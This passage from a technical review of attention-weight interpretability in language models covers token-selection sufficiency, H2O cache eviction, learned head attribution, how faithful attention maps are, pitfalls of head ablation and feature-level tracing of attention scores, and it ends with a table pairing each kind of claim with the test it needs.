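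Some of the advantage over random sets could come from nearby tokens, which heads attend to heavily and random sets contain few of. For question answering, Mudarisov and colleagues checked this by keeping only the first token and the N − 1 most recent ones. With 2,000 or 4,000 tokens of background text, this rule failed at every size up to 256 in both models. Choosing by attention worked with 32 and 64 tokens in Qwen-2.5-7B, and with 256 in Mistral-7B at the shorter length. Evidently, some useful tokens far back in the text receive high attention weights. The researchers report no such control for ordinary text prediction.

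The selected tokens also formed more distinct clusters than random tokens did among the vectors that a head sums. But as N varied, clearer clusters tended to accompany larger losses, and this relationship weakened or reversed in most cases when the smallest sets were excluded. A visible cluster is therefore not evidence that its tokens are sufficient.

### What happens when the text gets longer

Mudarisov and colleagues next gave the models between 256 and 2,048 tokens of context and always scored the same last 128 tokens. For Llama-3-8B on web text, the number of tokens needed at a 5 percent loss rose from 10 to 57 but fell as a share of the context, from 3.9 to 2.8 percent. The number rose from 16 to 78 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 76 to 504 for Gemma-7B.

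The additional text also improved the full models' predictions, so some of it must have been useful. To separate the effect of useful text from that of competition alone, the researchers used a test in which one sentence determines which of six rooms is the right answer. They kept that sentence and surrounded it with up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated book text.

Averaged over four models, attention to the supporting sentence fell to 44 percent of its original level, and the number of other tokens that ranked above its tokens grew 50-fold. Any given one of these other tokens became less likely to outrank the supporting sentence. In Llama-3-8B, that probability fell from 0.44 to 0.17, but there were over a hundred times as many other tokens.

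A simple formula shows why this raises the number of tokens a head must keep. Suppose K tokens are needed, the text has L tokens, and each competitor has a probability p of outranking the weakest needed token. The expected number of tokens to keep is

K + (L − K) · p

With five needed tokens and a p of 0.1, this is about 15 for a text of 100 tokens and about 405 for one of 4,000, although both texts contain the same useful information.

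The next table shows how many tokens each model needed to keep the loss on the answer within 0.10 of the full model's. An increase of 0.10 in the loss lowers the probability of the correct answer by about a tenth.

| Model | No added text | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | Rescaled, no added text | Rescaled, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 16 | 16 |
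| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 128 | 256 | 316 | – | – |
| Gemma-7B | 64 | 256 | over 256 | 760 | 32 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 64 | 256 | over 256 | 8 | 16 |

The full models also lost 10 to 23 percentage points of accuracy as text was added, so a small set in a long text may only preserve a poor answer. A sentence can lose more than half its accumulated attention mass because the text around it grew, even though it is just as relevant. This makes it unreliable to compare the mass of passages across texts of different lengths.

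### Lost content and lost strength

Rescaling the remaining weights reduced the number of tokens needed for text prediction in Gemma-7B from 226 to 7. Deleting weights without rescaling removes the content of the dropped tokens and also weakens the head's output, because the remaining weights sum to less than one.

Let M be the share of attention that remains, and let μ_kept and μ_dropped be the weighted averages of the two groups of values. The errors in the head's output are

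without rescaling: (1 − M) · μ_dropped

with rescaling: (1 − M) · (μ_dropped − μ_kept)

If all the values are the same and M is 0.6, dropping the tokens reduces the head's output to 60 percent of its original strength, and rescaling restores it exactly. The dropped tokens received 40 percent of the attention, but their values were no different from those of the tokens that were kept. Many of Gemma-7B's 226 tokens were probably redundant in this way.

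The problem was also concentrated in Gemma-7B's first layer. Limiting only that layer to 128 tokens per query raised the loss by 71 percent, and limiting a single head in it raised the loss by 62 percent on a smaller sample. Rescaling doesn't always help, though. When Mudarisov and colleagues ranked Mistral-7B's tokens by value-weighted attention and allowed a 10 percent loss, the number of tokens needed rose from 9 to 11.

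### Deleting tokens by accumulated attention

H2O, the 2023 memory-saving method, tests column sums directly. As the model generates text, H2O adds each new row of attention weights to a running total for every stored token. When the memory is full, it keeps the most recent tokens and deletes the older token with the lowest total. The older tokens it keeps for their high totals are the "heavy hitters" in the method's full name, Heavy-Hitter Oracle.

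In Chen and colleagues' comparison of maths scores, H2O clearly beat a rule that kept only the first few tokens and the most recent ones in about the same memory. Accumulated mass therefore identified useful tokens beyond the attention sinks and the recent text. This argues against explaining H2O's success by its keeping the sinks, which always have high totals and which models need to work at all.

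Past attention therefore predicts future need reasonably well but doesn't explain it. A rule that kept separators and ignored attention did slightly better, and Dangal and Shakya got no consistent gain from raising attention to function tokens. H2O also can't recover a token it has deleted. If a question at the end of a document is about a name that no token has attended to since page one, the running total of attention won't show that the name is going to be needed.

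### Learning which heads to count

Averaging attention over all heads gives equal weight to heads that affect the output and heads that don't. AT2 (Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead treats each head's attention as a separate feature and learns from ablations how much weight to give it. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images.

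Kang and colleagues divide each image into regions and block attention to random combinations of them in every layer and head. They record how much the probability of a reasoning step falls each time. A linear formula then learns to predict this effect from attention:

predicted effect of region k = Σ w_h · a_h[k], with the sum running over all heads h in all layers

Here a_h[k] is the average attention weight from the reasoning step's tokens to region k in head h, and w_h is the learned importance of that head. Training used 2,000 examples.

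In Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, ordinary averaged attention scored 0.40 at predicting the effects of blocking regions, barely better than the 0.31 for random scores. Random scores probably do this well because blocking more regions usually does more damage. The learned combination scored 0.72, about the same as the best slower method (0.71), and took about a hundredth of the time. The three other models gave similar results.

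Attention weights evidently contain a lot of information about what the output depends on, and averaging loses most of it. The learned combination predicts this dependence but doesn't show the mechanism behind it. A head may get a high w_h because it attends to the same regions as other heads that actually influence the output. Kang and colleagues also trained the combination only on examples that the model answered correctly, so it may be less reliable for diagnosing mistakes.

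### Maps that look meaningful without being so

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) set out to study how models connect a word such as "Labradoodle" with "dog", and concluded that attention maps can't show this. They found that the vector at a position becomes much less similar to its original token by the middle layers. They also shuffled the token vectors, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the maps still seemed to have linguistic structure.

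The first finding is weaker than it sounds, because a vector can drift away from its starting point when the model adds information about the same word. Kobayashi and colleagues found that each layer of BERT mixes in less than a fifth from other positions. The second finding matters more for anyone who reads groupings from a plot, because heads that attend to the previous token or to a sink will produce neat lines and blocks for any input, including nonsense. Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for either result, so it isn't clear how much of the apparent structure survived. A useful control would be to have people judge maps of real and shuffled texts side by side without knowing which is which.

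*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares last-layer attention with other measures in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using two tests. Sufficiency measures how closely the model preserves its output when it keeps the highly scored tokens, and comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when it loses them. Huang and Chan adjusted all the scores so that every method kept or removed the same expected share of the text.

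On sufficiency, attention averaged 0.493 in one model and 0.461 in the other, about as good as gradient methods and well above random scores (0.427 and 0.365). On comprehensiveness, it averaged 0.768 and 0.507, no better than random scores (0.779 and 0.499). This can happen when a text repeats itself, because the attended words may be enough for the answer, but the rest of the text may be enough too.

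Much of attention's poor result in the first model comes from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, where attention scored 1.574, compared with 1.888 for random scores. On the other four datasets, attention averaged 0.57, ahead of random scores at 0.50 and slightly ahead of the gradient methods. In the second model, attention and most gradient methods were close to random, with or without BoolQ. There is therefore little reason to rank gradient methods above attention in general, and results from either should be checked with an intervention.

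Heads can also attend strongly but contribute little. Kadem and Zheng report that in an earlier pruning study, the heads with the highest average attention weights were not always the most important. All heads have the same average weight for a given text, so "highest average" can only refer to heads that concentrate their attention on a few tokens. Heads that attend mostly to a sink fit that description.

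### How head ablation can mislead

Ablation is more direct than reading attention maps, but it can also mislead. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* found existing code that makes the mistake described earlier of zeroing a head only after the output matrix has mixed the heads. On GPT-2 small, this produced a ranking of important heads that was almost unrelated to the correct one, and the error can't be detected from the ranking alone.

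Accuracy can also miss the effect of removing a head. GPT-2 scored 99.5 percent on copying the fourth word of a repeated sequence and 0 percent on simple addition. Its accuracy on addition can't fall any further, whichever heads are removed. On copying, removing a head can make the correct word much less probable without changing the model's top choice. Measuring the log probability of the correct answer avoids both problems.

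The study used this score and the correct code to choose the five most important heads on half of the copying examples, then tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. Removing a random head lowered it by 0.029, and removing another head from the same layers lowered it by 0.051. The five heads clearly matter, but perhaps not specifically for copying. Removing them also affected addition, and the difference in effect between the two tasks was not significant (p = 0.078), nor was it in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Four of the five are in the first two layers, whose output all later layers build on.

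A small effect can be just as misleading. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues had to alter 3 to 10 percent of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads to change one behaviour. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They attribute this to later heads compensating when an earlier one stops attending. Removing a single head may therefore have little effect even if the model normally uses it, while removing hundreds damages almost everything, as the control group in Bogdan and colleagues' receiver-head experiment showed.

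The individual head may also be the wrong unit of analysis. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary evidence for attention superposition, in which a model spreads one attention behaviour over several heads and uses each head for several behaviours. They trained 100,000 features to replace an attention layer. Each feature moves one kind of information, using its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they allowed each feature only one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. A similar test on the value vectors of two layers suggested that some behaviours are also spread across layers.

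Some of these features give positive weight to the current token and negative weight to the previous one, which is possible when one head's pattern is subtracted from another's. Adding up attention weights can't reveal this subtraction, because the weights are never negative.

### Why a head attends where it does

Even a perfect map of attention weights shows only where a head attends. For example, when a prompt mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and its next sentence breaks off after the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The map shows attention from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", but not whether the head attends there because "Sally" is a name, because it follows the previous "Aunt", or for some other reason.

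Kamath and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, trace the attention score back to its ingredients. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features with recognisable meanings, such as "first name". If position t contains feature i with strength a_i[t] and direction f_i, the score before scaling and softmax becomes

q[t]·k[s] = Σ a_i[t] · a_j[s] · (f_iᵀ W_QK f_j) + remainder, with the sum running over all pairs of features i and j

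W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices, and the remainder contains constant terms and whatever the features don't capture. Each term pairs a feature at the attending token with one at the attended token, so the largest terms suggest why the score is high.

Suppose a head at the second "Aunt" gives "Sally" a score of 4, with 3 points from a feature for aunts' names and 1 point that any name receives. "Tom", a name elsewhere in the text, receives only the 1 point. If these are the only candidates, "Sally" receives e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹), or 95 percent of the attention. Another aunt's name with a score of 4 would cut this to 49 percent, although the reasons for attending to "Sally" would be unchanged. The method explains the scores but not this competition between tokens, a limitation that Kamath and colleagues acknowledge.

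In the real model, the relevant heads combined a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where those heads computed their attention scores. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. This test is much stronger evidence than the map because it changes the supposed reason for attending and leaves the rest of the token intact.

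A sum over heads can also hide which heads are attending. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. The positions are the same in both cases, so the total attention between them could look nearly the same for opposite answers. When Kamath and colleagues replaced the yellow feature with a red one in the input to these heads' queries, attention shifted from the first set to the second and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

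The method doesn't yet automatically identify the features that keep attention away from a token, and the examples mostly ignore the effect of word order. In a multiple-choice question, the heads attended to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature, but the researchers couldn't fully trace how the model determined which option was correct. The researchers also name each head's role based on the prompt they are studying, and expect that the same head may do other things in other texts.

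### Which test each claim needs

Each claim in the table needs its own evidence, and a result for one row doesn't carry over to the next.

| Claim | Test | Comparison or precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Later tokens attend strongly to this span | Add up its attention mass | Divide by what even attention would give at that position, and state which tokens the total leaves out |
| The model groups these tokens | Compare their rows and their attention to one another | Use shuffled text and other runs of the same length and position |
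| A head takes a lot of content from this token | Use value-weighted attention, or set the token's value to zero | Check whether contributions from different heads cancel |
| The prediction depends on this token | Block attention to it, or replace it | Do the same to random tokens and to tokens at a similar distance |
| These tokens are sufficient | Keep only these tokens | Test with and without rescaling, and against the first token plus the most recent ones |
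| The amount of attention matters, apart from the content | Change the weights and hold the values fixed | Stop later layers from recomputing the content, or measure how much it changes |
| This head matters for a task | Remove it before the output matrix combines the heads | Choose heads on separate data, score log probabilities, and include matched heads and a second task |
| The head attends because of a particular property | Change that property only in the query or the key | Check that the attention moves and that the answer changes with it |
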